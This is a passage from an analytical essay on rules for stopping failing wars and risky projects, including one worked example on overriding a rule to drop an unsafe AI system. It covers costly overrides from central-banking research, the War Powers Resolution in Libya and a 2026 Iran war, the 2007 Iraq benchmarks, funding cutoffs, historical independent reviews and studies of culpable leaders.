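Ulysses bound himself, but a government that writes a stopping rule mostly binds later ministers and officers, who may ask why they should obey people who knew less about the war. Elster once saw constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. Elster (2000), in a book also called *Ulysses Unbound*, moved closer to the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that in politics people only try to bind others. Ulysses also had a crew that would ignore his orders to release him. A state needs some body that the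 leader can't simply order to drop the rule.

### An override that carries a price

Economists have studied a similar problem in central banking. A government would like to promise low inflation, but it is later tempted to break the promise to raise employment. It can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but that banker will do too little in a severe recession. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) proposed letting the government dismiss the banker, but with a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme crisis the benefit would be greater, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid dismissal. The threat makes policy more flexible in a crisis, even though the government never has to carry it out.

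The same reasoning applies to an unsafe AI system. Suppose the rule requires the state to drop any system with a q of 3%, so that the expected harm of keeping it is 30. In three cases out of four A is 10, and in the fourth an unforeseen emergency makes it 50. Keeping the system is then worth −20 in an ordinary case and 20 in an emergency. Suppose also that the leader would find it embarrassing to drop the system, and privately counts keeping it as worth 25 more than it is. The country's results, compared with dropping the system, are:

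| | Ordinary case | Emergency | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader chooses freely | −20 | 20 | −10 |
| Override with the right price | 0 | 20 | 5 |

An override is worth 5 to the leader in an ordinary case (−20 + 25) and 45 in an emergency. Any penalty between 5 and 45 stops the leader from overriding the rule in ordinary cases but not in emergencies. In the table, only the leader bears the penalty, for instance through lost support. If the override also causes the country a loss of 10, the average falls to 2.5, which is still better than either alternative.

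An override that carries a penalty is therefore best when nobody can describe the emergencies in advance and leaders want the override most in the cases where the country most needs it. Leaders with no bias should choose freely. If leaders are most desperate for the override when it is unjustified, a rigid rule is better. For example, a leader who faces disgrace over an ordinary failure might overvalue keeping the system by 70. The override would then be worth 50 to that leader in an ordinary case, so any penalty high enough to prevent it would also prevent the justified override. A rigid rule is also safer when a wrong override does so much harm that even a few would outweigh the benefit of all the right ones.

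Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can precisely set the penalty for overriding a central bank. They also note that nobody can define an extreme situation exactly, so an opportunistic government may use the override too early. The British Treasury, for example, can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and people will disagree about what those are.

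Their alternative is an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. In their model, some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to inflate, but when they are new they have a reason to vote for zero inflation too, to build a reputation. They stop doing so when a shock is large enough. An AI review board built this way could be strict in ordinary cases and flexible in emergencies without giving ministers an override. But the incentive depends on others seeing the votes, which wartime secrecy might prevent.

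Secrecy can also remove the penalty for an override. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, argues that the penalty comes from an audience that notices when a leader breaks a commitment and can punish the leader for it. Voters can remove a government but rarely follow the details well enough to forgive a justified exception, while experts can tell a good excuse from a bad one but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank regularly missed its monetary targets and kept its reputation because it explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons.

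If a wartime override is secret, voters don't hear of it and most experts can't judge it, so the leader faces almost no penalty for it when it is most tempting. A state could restore some of the penalty by requiring the leader to justify the override immediately to a security-cleared committee that includes political opponents, and to publish the decision after a fixed delay. The committee could excuse an override made in a real emergency. Publication would matter less to a leader who expected to have left office by then.

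## Have deadlines, benchmarks and funding limits ended wars?

Since 1973 the US Congress has tried to limit wars with a general deadline, benchmarks for progress, and funding cutoffs. Only the cutoffs clearly stopped any fighting, and Congress mostly imposed them after troops had left or the president had promised to withdraw them.

### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from going to war alone. A president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely (Anderson, 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First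 60 Days*).

On paper this is a strict stopping rule, because the war ends if Congress does nothing. But the rule does not measure success or failure, so it applies equally whether the country is winning or losing. It tests only whether the president can get a majority in Congress. It could therefore end a war worth continuing because Congress is divided, or allow a hopeless one because Congress is enthusiastic about it.

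A weak point of the War Powers Resolution is that, in practice, the president's lawyers decide whether the president has reached the limit. Congress did not define "hostilities" in the law. The House committee that drafted it wrote that the word included confrontations in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower working definition, under which American units had to be exchanging fire with hostile forces. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* gives more weight to the committee's definition, since its members wrote the law and the executive branch tried to veto it.

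Enforcement is also weak. The law does not cut off money on day 61, and judges have dismissed lawsuits over the deadline without deciding whether the president broke it. The law originally let Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which needs only simple majorities in both chambers and which the president can't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision of another law in *INS v. Chadha*, and most lawyers think its reasoning covers this one too. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, which has the force of law, but the president can veto that, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

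These changes greatly reduce the support a president needs in Congress to keep fighting. Under the law as written, fighting past day 60 requires a majority in both chambers. If the president ignores the deadline and the courts stay out, Congress can try to order a withdrawal, but 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain a veto.

### Libya in 2011

President Obama reported to Congress in March 2011 that American forces had joined a bombing campaign in Libya, which NATO soon took over. The sixtieth day passed in May and the campaign continued until October. According to Just Security, the administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities, for a combination of four reasons:

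- American forces had a limited, supporting role.
- They were in little danger, since there were no ground troops.
- The risk of escalation was low.
- They used limited means, mainly strikes on air defences and drone attacks on particular targets.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which usually settles such questions for the executive branch, disagreed. Obama followed other lawyers who thought he could continue. A president who can choose between legal opinions can pick one that allows him to continue, much as a sponsor who chooses the reviewer can pick a favorable one.

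The argument has some basis in the law's history, since Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War, in which tens of thousands of American soldiers had died. But it would let a president bomb a country indefinitely as long as that country could not shoot back. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, although it had reported the first strike under the same law.

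On the same day in June 2011, the House voted against authorising the Libya operation and against restricting its funding. The refusal to authorise it would have ended American participation if stopping had been the effective default. But continuing was the default, so the vote against restricting funding allowed participation to go on.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported the operation to Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day clock ran out on 1 May. On 7 April he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. American forces began a blockade of Iran's ports on 13 April, and on 19 April they fired on an Iranian-flagged ship and seized it. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, quotes Hegseth telling senators on 30 April that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire".

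On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". He added that Iran still posed a significant threat. American forces stayed in the region and on 4 May began a mission to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which soon led to exchanges of fire. Hegseth called this mission "separate and distinct" from the February campaign.

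Opposition in Congress grew after the deadline. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, changed sides on 30 April, saying that continuing past 60 days was unlawful. On 19 May a Senate majority voted to bring a joint resolution out of committee. On 3 June the House passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw forces from hostilities with Iran (Anderson, 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). That day government watchdogs announced a review that the law requires for overseas operations lasting more than 60 days. Administration officials still maintained that hostilities had concluded (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*).

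The Senate adopted the House's resolution on 23 June. It was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction to a president since the law took effect in 1973 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). Four Republican senators voted for it, but it lacked the force of law (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). A day later the Senate rejected a joint resolution that could have become binding. *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that two Republicans had switched their votes after Trump complained angrily to Republican senators. Both said they wanted to leave room for negotiations, since the United States and Iran had just signed a memorandum meant to preserve the ceasefire.

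The memorandum did not last. Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and American forces struck Iran on 7 July. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, which his administration treated as opening a new 60-day window (Zengerle, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Four days later Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence authorisation bill in protest at the war. The vote was 50–46 in favour of proceeding, with 60 needed (DeCamp, *Senate Democrats Block Advancement of $1.1 Trillion NDAA Over Iran War*, 2026). On 23 July the House again voted to end the war and the Senate again refused. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, argued that a forced withdrawal would be "a huge blow to American credibility" (CNBC, *Congress splits on war powers resolutions*, 2026).

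The second window, counted from the July letter, closed on about 8 September, but the war continued. On 15 September the House voted for a third time to end it, as Arab News' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports. On 24 September the Senate defeated a resolution by one vote, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, before the new members took their seats, the Senate rejected the House's September resolution, which Al Jazeera's *Senate Republicans in US reject measure to limit Trump’s war powers* (2026) describes as largely symbolic.

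| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Votes for and against limiting the war | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Anderson |
| 19 May (first step only) | Senate | 50–47 | Anderson |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Anderson |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | The Week |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | CNBC |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | CNBC |
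| 15 September | House | 220–204 | Arab News |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | The National |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Al Jazeera |

Democrats will have comfortable majorities when the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Their best chance is to attach limits on the war to legislation that Trump needs.

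### What the lawyers dispute

The main facts are undisputed. Trump conceded in his May letter that hostilities began on 28 February, and Congress never passed a law specifically authorising them. The American military announced that it had fired on the Iranian ship in April. The disagreement is over what these facts mean under the law.

Precedent supports the administration's argument that a ceasefire ends the 60-day clock. During the 1987–88 Tanker War, the Reagan administration treated clashes with Iran as separate incidents, each with its own clock. The Obama administration did the same with early strikes on Islamic State in 2014, as did the Biden administration with strikes on Iran-backed militias in 2023 and 2024. The argument is also partly sensible, because a president who stops fighting has done what the law requires, and a later enemy attack may need a quick response. Ending the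 clock at a ceasefire also gives the president a reason to seek one before day 60.

It is much less convincing when applied to the May letter. The law also covers imminent hostilities, and Trump was repeatedly threatening to resume them. A blockade is an act of war that depends on the threat of force. Earlier administrations usually filed a new report for each incident, but the Trump administration published none after seizing the ship in April. Just Security also notes that Trump told an audience "We're in a war" on the day he sent the letter.

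The claim that a new clock started in July is somewhat stronger. There had been a formal agreement, the administration said that Iran had broken it, and this time Trump filed a report. However, he said further action was meant to ensure that Iran "ceases being a threat", which sounds like the same war. IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, objected at a hearing that the president could use a temporary ceasefire to end the clock just when it became inconvenient. If any ceasefire resets the clock, a president can fight for 59 days, pause for one and start again, staying at war 98% of the time without reaching the limit.

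Hegseth's phrase "pauses or stops" covers two different rules. By 7 April the clock had run for 36 days. If the ceasefire only paused it, 24 days were left when fighting resumed on 7 July, and the limit was reached at the end of that month. If the ceasefire reset it, the administration had until September. A pause seems the better rule, because it doesn't count days of peace towards the limit or give a president a full new period after a brief ceasefire. Someone other than the president would still need to decide when fighting had stopped.

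Trump has also called the 60-day requirement "totally unconstitutional", though he did not argue this in the May letter. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress can generally impose such a limit. When Murkowski pressed Hegseth in July about the restarted clock, he replied that the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution were sufficient, in which case it would not matter when the clock started.

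The executive branch bases its broad view of those powers partly on the claim that Congress has long accepted presidents' use of force. Anderson argues that the June resolution weakens this claim even though it can't bind the president. Some judges have declined to act because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president, so the resolution could also make judges more willing to hear a case.

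The deadline's effect on the war itself is hard to judge. The April ceasefire came 38 days after the first strikes, when Trump was also under economic and diplomatic pressure. Anderson thinks presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations so they can claim to comply, which is a real but soft constraint. The clearest effect is on votes, since Collins gave the missed deadline as her reason for changing sides.

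None of this shows whether the war should have ended. A senator could reasonably oppose withdrawal during negotiations, because the threat of more fighting may win concessions. But the same argument could be made at almost any point in a war, so it can't show that this was a bad time to stop.

Murkowski sought to authorise some continued use of force while requiring measures of success, notice of any change in objectives, and exit criteria. Senate leaders refused to give her proposal a fast-track vote because the law requires members to introduce such authorisations at least 30 days before the time limit expires.

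### Iraq's 18 benchmarks

Congress had tried setting measures of success in 2007. That January, President George W. Bush announced the "surge", which would send more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq to give Iraqi leaders enough security to reach a political settlement. Congress passed a war-funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal, and Bush vetoed it on 1 May. Later that month Congress provided the money under a law that set 18 benchmarks instead of a timetable. The benchmarks came from commitments that the Iraqi government had first made in 2006, and Bush had already said that he would hold it to its promises.

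The law required GAO, Congress's audit office, to judge by 1 September whether Iraq had met each benchmark. GAO found that Iraq had met 3, partly met 4 and not met 11.

| Type of benchmark | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political and legislative | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Economic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three successes were protecting the rights of minority parties in parliament, setting up committees to support the Baghdad security plan, and establishing joint security stations in the city. Iraq had not passed a law to share oil revenue or disarmed its militias. GAO could not confirm that sectarian violence had fallen.

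The administration reported much better results than GAO. In July it found satisfactory progress on 8 benchmarks, unsatisfactory progress on 8, and results that were mixed or too early to judge on 2. In September it raised the number of satisfactory ones to 9. Much of the gap arose because Congress had set an easier standard for the administration's assessment of its own policy. GAO had to report whether Iraq had met the benchmarks, while the president had to report only whether it was making satisfactory progress towards them. A parliamentary committee that was still reviewing the constitution could therefore count as satisfactory progress but not as a benchmark met.

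Even GAO's stricter findings had little force. Congress had set no number of failures that would end the surge. The only penalty, which the president could waive, was the loss of some economic aid to Iraq. A few days after GAO reported, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, testified that violence was falling and that the surge troops could leave by the following summer. Later in September, the Senate split 47 to 47 on a proposal for a wider withdrawal, which needed 60 votes to pass.

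Ryan Crocker, the American ambassador, told senators that Iraq could miss most of the benchmarks and still be improving, or meet them without achieving reconciliation. Events over the next year partly supported him. Violence fell sharply as Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda, a major Shia militia declared a ceasefire and the extra troops spread through Baghdad. Most of the benchmarks tracked laws passed in the capital rather than agreements reached in the provinces. A rule that ended the surge based on GAO's September findings would have stopped it just as security was improving.

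The surge was supposed to produce a political settlement in Iraq, and the benchmarks measured progress towards one. Iraq passed several of the laws the benchmarks called for in 2008, and by that summer the administration rated progress on 15 benchmarks as satisfactory. The oil law never passed, and many Sunnis remained hostile to the government. In 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul and much of northern and western Iraq. The political benchmarks may have been a better guide to the next six years than to the next six months. A useful stopping rule would have needed both short-term and long-term indicators, each with a threshold and a date.

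### Cutting off the money

Congress most clearly stopped an American military campaign in 1973, when it ended the bombing of Cambodia. In June it passed a bill that would have cut off funding for the bombing at once, and Nixon vetoed it. The House failed to override the veto, but the financial year was ending and the government needed new money. Members threatened to attach the ban to one essential bill after another. Nixon accepted a compromise, and on 1 July he signed laws prohibiting spending on combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August. The bombing stopped on that date.

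Here the limit was probably a cause, since Nixon had fought to continue and gave way only when refusing would have cost him other funding. In Vietnam, it stopped Nixon and his successor from sending American aircraft back, but it did not bring the ground troops home, because the last of them had left in March under the Paris peace agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later argued that the limit removed the threat that made North Vietnam respect the agreement. On his view, the cut-off was a false stop. That assumes that further bombing would have achieved what years of it had not, and that the public would have supported it.

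The deadline also unintentionally weakened the case that the bombing was already illegal. Earlier that summer, a member of Congress and several air force officers sued to stop it, and a federal appeals court treated the compromise as congressional approval for the bombing until 15 August.

After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced that the troops would leave Somalia by 31 March 1994. Congress then prohibited funding for the military operation after that date unless it approved an extension. The troops left on time. Clinton had already decided to withdraw them before Congress acted, though the law would have made it harder for him to change his mind.

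This pattern fits how Congress works. Members rarely deny money to troops in combat, so they tend to impose cut-offs when a war is already unpopular and the president is looking for a way out. Most cut-offs will therefore coincide with a withdrawal whether or not they cause it. Cambodia is stronger evidence because the president resisted the cut-off.

### Why some limits held

| | What happens if nobody acts | Who measures | Enforcement | Cost of continuing anyway |
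| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War Powers Resolution, Libya and Iran | On paper, forces withdraw; in practice, the war goes on | The president's lawyers | Courts that have avoided ruling; pressure in Congress | Criticism and some lost votes |
| Iraq benchmarks, 2007 | The war goes on | GAO and the White House, by different standards | Loss of some aid, which the president can waive | A bad report |
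| Indochina, 1973 | Money for combat lapses on 15 August | The calendar | Spending without legal authority | Winning a new law, or openly breaking this one |
| Somalia, 1994 | Money for the operation lapses on 31 March | The calendar | Spending without legal authority | Winning an extension, or openly breaking the law |

The two funding limits left little to interpret because they set dates. Lawyers can argue about whether drone strikes are hostilities, but it is much harder to dispute whether a deadline has passed. However, a fixed date applies regardless of how the war is going. The benchmarks were tied to progress in the war, but they did not require anyone to stop. Congress has not yet combined the two approaches for a war, for example by letting funds lapse on a fixed date unless an outside body finds that the campaign has met agreed conditions.

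A fixed date can also work without Congress. In 2008 the United States agreed with Iraq that all American forces would leave by the end of 2011. The Obama administration later discussed keeping some there, but the talks failed over legal immunity for the troops, and the troops left in December 2011. The president could not extend the deadline without Iraq's consent. American forces returned in 2014 at the Iraqi government's request to fight Islamic State, so a deadline that works may not keep troops out for long.

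Just Security recommends amending the War Powers Resolution to define hostilities, shorten the deadline and cut off funds automatically once the deadline expires. Hostilities would then again end by default in practice. But a president would probably veto the amendment, and its supporters would need the same two-thirds majorities to override the veto that they can't get for ending a war.

Refusing extra money for a war is easier than overriding a veto. An override takes 67 senators if all of them vote, but only 41 can block an ordinary funding bill by filibuster, although a majority can sometimes avoid the filibuster through a special budget procedure. Refusal acts slowly, however, because the early costs of any American war are covered by the regular defence budget, which Congress approves before it knows what the war will be. The administration asked for $87.6 billion in July 2026, mainly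 because of the war. By then it put the war's cost at $37.5 billion, less than 4% of an annual military budget of about $1 trillion, so the Pentagon could fight for months before it needed to ask for more.

Voting to fund a war can also weaken the War Powers Resolution's deadline. Murkowski asked Hegseth whether the administration would treat the extra funds as authorisation for the war, citing a 1999 Justice Department opinion on Kosovo that an appropriation could satisfy the resolution. He said he would consult the Pentagon's lawyers. Anderson advises legislators to state in any funding bill that the money does not authorise military operations.

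## Have independent reviews changed failing wartime campaigns?

Governments at war sometimes ask people outside a campaign whether it is working. Of four well-known reviews, only the one at Gallipoli in 1915 led a government to end the campaign. A review of the Vietnam War in 1968 helped stop the United States from sending ever more troops, but American forces fought on for almost five more years. After reviews of British bombing in 1941 and of the Iraq War in 2006, each government continued its campaign with a different aim and more resources.

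### Gallipoli, 1915

In April 1915 Allied troops landed on the Gallipoli peninsula in the Ottoman Empire, hoping to open the sea route to Constantinople. Six months later they still held only narrow strips of coast. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, asked the commander, Sir Ian Hamilton, how many men he would lose in an evacuation. Hamilton answered that he might lose half the force. The government recalled him and sent General Sir Charles Monro in his place. Kitchener asked Monro to judge, on purely military grounds, whether to evacuate or attack again, and how many troops a new attack would need.

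Monro arrived on 28 October, toured the beaches on 30 October and recommended evacuation the next day. Winston Churchill, the campaign's best-known sponsor, later wrote of him: "He came, he saw, he capitulated."

Monro had played no part in the campaign, but he wasn't neutral. He had been commanding an army in France and already believed that the Allies had to win on the Western Front. His reasons were therefore more useful than his conclusion, because other people could check them. The troops had nowhere to rest out of range of Ottoman guns, and the enemy overlooked most of their trenches. Bulgaria had just joined the war on Germany's side, so Germany would soon be able to send the Ottomans heavy artillery by rail.

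Kitchener resisted the advice. He consulted the three corps commanders, and two of them agreed with Monro. He briefly tried to give the command to General William Birdwood, who disagreed with Monro. Kitchener then went to see the peninsula for himself, and on 22 November he recommended leaving two of the three main positions. While the cabinet argued, a storm killed more than 200 soldiers there. Ministers agreed to the withdrawal on 7 December, and the last troops left on 9 January 1916, ten weeks after Monro's recommendation.

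Monro had expected to lose 30–40% of the force in an evacuation, but almost nobody died. In the forward-looking test, he underestimated V, the value of stopping. Overestimating the losses from stopping can prolong a campaign as much as exaggerating its prospects. His estimate had some basis, since the evacuation depended on calm seas and on deceiving the Ottomans. But the staff worked out how to evacuate only after the argument over whether to leave had begun, and an earlier plan would have given ministers a better estimate.

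### British night bombing, 1941

At the start of the Second World War, the Royal Air Force relied on its bomber crews to report whether they had hit their targets. By 1941 it was fitting some bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. Butt worked for Cherwell, not the air force.

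Among crews who reported attacking their target in June and July 1941, Butt found that these proportions had come within five miles of it:

| Where or when | Within five miles |
| --- | --- |
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers almost 80 square miles, so even crews counted as successful might have bombed a different town. The figures also left out crews who never claimed to have reached the target.

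Senior air force officers disputed the statistics. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, doubted that such inaccurate bombing could have caused the damage Britain attributed to it. Others pointed to bad weather and the small share of aircraft that carried cameras. These were reasonable questions but a weak defence. With 633 photographs, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than about four percentage points. For most crews to have found their targets, the crews with cameras would have had to be much worse than the rest.

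In a rival study in September, the air staff used the damage that German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, told Churchill that such a force could win the war in six months. When Churchill expressed doubt, the air staff claimed only that bombing would weaken Germany enough for British troops to return to Europe.

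In November, after Bomber Command lost 37 aircraft in one night, the government ordered it to scale back its attacks for the winter. Attacks on morale were not new, but in February 1942 an air staff directive made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, the campaign's main target. A crew that could not find a factory could often find a city, so the same bombing looked much more successful when judged by the new aim.

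Cherwell, whose review had exposed the failure, became one of the chief advocates of the new aim. In March he argued that bombers could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. Two other scientific advisers, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought his estimate was about five and six times too high, respectively. The government continued anyway. Cherwell had been independent of the air force when he ordered the review, but he believed in bombing and did not want to end it.

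The review did improve the campaign. It gave the air force a strong reason to adopt radio navigation and, in August 1942, a specialist force to mark targets with flares. Bombing became much more accurate over the next two years. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany directly in 1942, so V was low. Historians still dispute whether the campaign was justified, given that more than 55,000 aircrew and hundreds of thousands of German civilians died. But nobody had said what level of German morale would show that the new aim had failed, so later photographs could not provide evidence of failure as Butt's had for the old aim.

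### Vietnam, 1968

In late January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The American military then asked for about 206,000 troops on top of the roughly 500,000 already there. President Johnson asked Clark Clifford, the incoming defence secretary, to lead a review of the request.

Clifford was a friend of Johnson and had publicly supported the war, though he had privately argued against escalating it in 1965. His task was to work out how to meet the request, but he also questioned whether it made sense. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether 206,000 troops would be enough, how long the war would last and what the plan for winning it was. They could not tell him. The group's written report of 4 March cautiously recommended sending about 22,000 troops and postponing the rest of the decision. Clifford went further and spent the following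 weeks trying to turn Johnson against escalation.

He also encouraged Johnson to reconvene the "Wise Men", a group of mostly retired officials and generals who advised the president informally. In November 1967 almost all of them had told Johnson to continue his policy. On 25 March 1968 three officials from the State Department, the military and the CIA gave the group a much bleaker account of the war. The next day most of the group told Johnson that the United States could not achieve its aims in the time available and should begin to disengage. A few, including General Maxwell Taylor, disagreed. Johnson was so surprised that he asked to hear the briefings himself.

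The Wise Men's change of mind is hard to reconcile with the view that people who backed a project cannot judge it. Several had helped take the country into the war, including McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser when Johnson sent the first combat troops. The evidence and the people presenting it had changed between the two meetings. Most of the group also no longer held office, so they had less to lose than Johnson by changing their minds.

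On 31 March Johnson announced a halt to bombing over most of North Vietnam and a small troop increase, and said that he would not run for re-election. It is hard to say how much the reviews contributed. He had already moved away from the full troop request before the Wise Men met. Eugene McCarthy, an anti-war senator, had nearly beaten him in the New Hampshire primary, and a run on the dollar had made a larger war look unaffordable. The decision limited the war but did not end it, and more than half of all American deaths in Vietnam came after March 1968.

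### Iraq, 2006

Congress set up the Iraq Study Group in March 2006. James Baker, a former secretary of state, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, led the group of five Republicans and five Democrats. Its members held no posts in the Bush administration and could question officials and commanders. But they spent only four days in Baghdad, and all but one stayed inside its fortified government district.

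The group found that the official figures understated the violence. The military had reported 93 attacks or other significant acts of violence for one day in July 2006, but a careful review of the reports found 1,100. Officials had chosen a definition that left out most of the incidents, which is the kind of error that independent reviewers are well placed to find.

In December the group described the situation as "grave and deteriorating". It advised the United States to concentrate on training and supporting the Iraqi army so that most American combat brigades could leave by early 2008. Its 79 recommendations also included talking to Iran and Syria, and making American support depend on Iraqi political progress. The group accepted that a short-term increase in troops might help to stabilise Baghdad if the American commander thought it would work.

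President Bush had meanwhile started his own White House review and was listening to outside advisers who wanted more troops. In January 2007 he announced the surge, which changed the main military task from handing over security to Iraqi forces to protecting the population. Bush also appointed a new commander and a new defence secretary, Robert Gates, who had belonged to the study group until his nomination. Changing the people in charge therefore helped the president continue the war rather than end it.

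The Iraq Study Group had called the existing policy a failure, and Bush abandoned that policy, so his decision was not simply a refusal to listen. Violence then fell, although Iraq missed most of its political benchmarks in 2007. The episode shows more clearly how easily a leader with several reviews can choose among them. If the law had made the study group's recommendation the default, Bush would have had to explain why the evidence for the surge was better.

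### Why some reviews had more effect

| Review | Ordered by | Reviewers' position | Question | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallipoli | War secretary | New to the campaign, but favoured another front | Leave or attack again? | Monro commanded the force |
| Night bombing | Churchill's scientific adviser | Outside the air force | How accurate are the crews? | None |
| Vietnam | President | Most had supported the war | How to meet a troop request, later widened | Clifford ran the Pentagon |
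| Iraq | Congress | Outside the administration, from both parties | What should policy be? | None |

The reviewers with the most formal independence had the least success in stopping a campaign. Butt and the Iraq Study Group could only report, while Monro and Clifford each held an important post, and ignoring either would have meant an open disagreement at the top of the government. Four famous cases can't establish a general rule. Monro and Clifford also dealt with a specific choice about what to do next, so that and their power may both have mattered.

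How the question was posed probably made a difference. Kitchener had to accept or reject an evacuation, whereas the air staff could accept that crews missed their targets and still argue for bombing larger ones. Butt's report might have had more effect if the government had decided in advance that a hit rate below, say, one in two would end the attacks unless the cabinet approved a new campaign.

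Stopping was also easier where the government had another use for its resources. The troops at Gallipoli could fight elsewhere, and Monro favoured the Western Front partly because he thought they would be more useful there. Bomber Command had no comparable alternative, since its crews and aircraft existed to bomb. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to look for a new aim when the old one fails, so someone outside it needs to judge whether the new aim is better or only makes failure harder to prove.

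### Do new leaders end wars?

All four reviews needed a political leader to act on them, and a leader who started a war has a particular reason not to. Suppose settling now is worth −20 to the country, while fighting on has a 10% chance of a victory worth 50 and a 90% chance of a defeat worth −60, for an average of −49. The country should settle, but if voters would remove the leader after either a settlement or a defeat, the leader can stay in office only by fighting on and winning. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. A successor whom nobody blames for the war could accept the settlement.

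Croco (2011) tested part of this argument in *The Decider's Dilemma*. Croco counts leaders as culpable if they were in power when the war began, or took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. According to Croco's *Understanding Leader Behavior*, the data cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. Voters and other domestic audiences punished culpable leaders who lost but spared losing leaders who were not culpable. Culpable leaders were also more likely than others to achieve a favourable outcome.

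This work's main finding concerns how wars end, not how long they last, although researchers often cite it as evidence that wars end sooner under new leaders. It gives some support to that claim about timing. In any given month, the odds of fighting on rather than settling for a loss or a draw were about twice as high for culpable leaders as for other leaders. With controls for military strength, war aims and democracy, the estimate was similar but only marginally significant. Given the favourable outcomes, some leaders who refused to settle may have been right.

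*War outcomes and leader tenure* refines the finding about punishment. How long culpable leaders stay in office depends on the war's outcome if they lead democracies or are autocrats who are easy to remove. Tenure does not depend on the outcome for more secure autocrats, so they should have less need to gamble.

Evidence from civil wars is stronger. In *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, Prorok (2015) found that leaders responsible for a war were 69% less likely to make concessions to end it. They were also 315% more likely to end with either a major victory or total defeat, as one would expect if they were gambling. In *Led Astray*, which covers civil conflicts from 1980 to 2011, Prorok (2018) found that wars were less likely to end while responsible leaders held power. But rebel leaders may face prison or death if they lose, so these results may not apply to a president who faces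 an election.

The figures for wars between states are less impressive. *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers 84 wars between 1849 and 2003, counting each country in each war separately, for a total of 271 cases. After two years, about 25% of wars were still going on under culpable leaders, compared with 15% under others. That comparison does not adjust for other differences between the wars, and in the statistical models that did, culpability had no significant effect on whether a war ended.

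Cochran (2022), in *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, studied 85 leaders in long, costly military interventions abroad, similar to Vietnam and Iraq. Of the leaders who had started a war, 14% ended it without winning while in office, compared with 34% of those who inherited one. Most leaders in both groups fought on until they won or left office. Some of the new leaders may have been winning and had little reason to stop, but Cochran found others who escalated wars they privately thought pointless.

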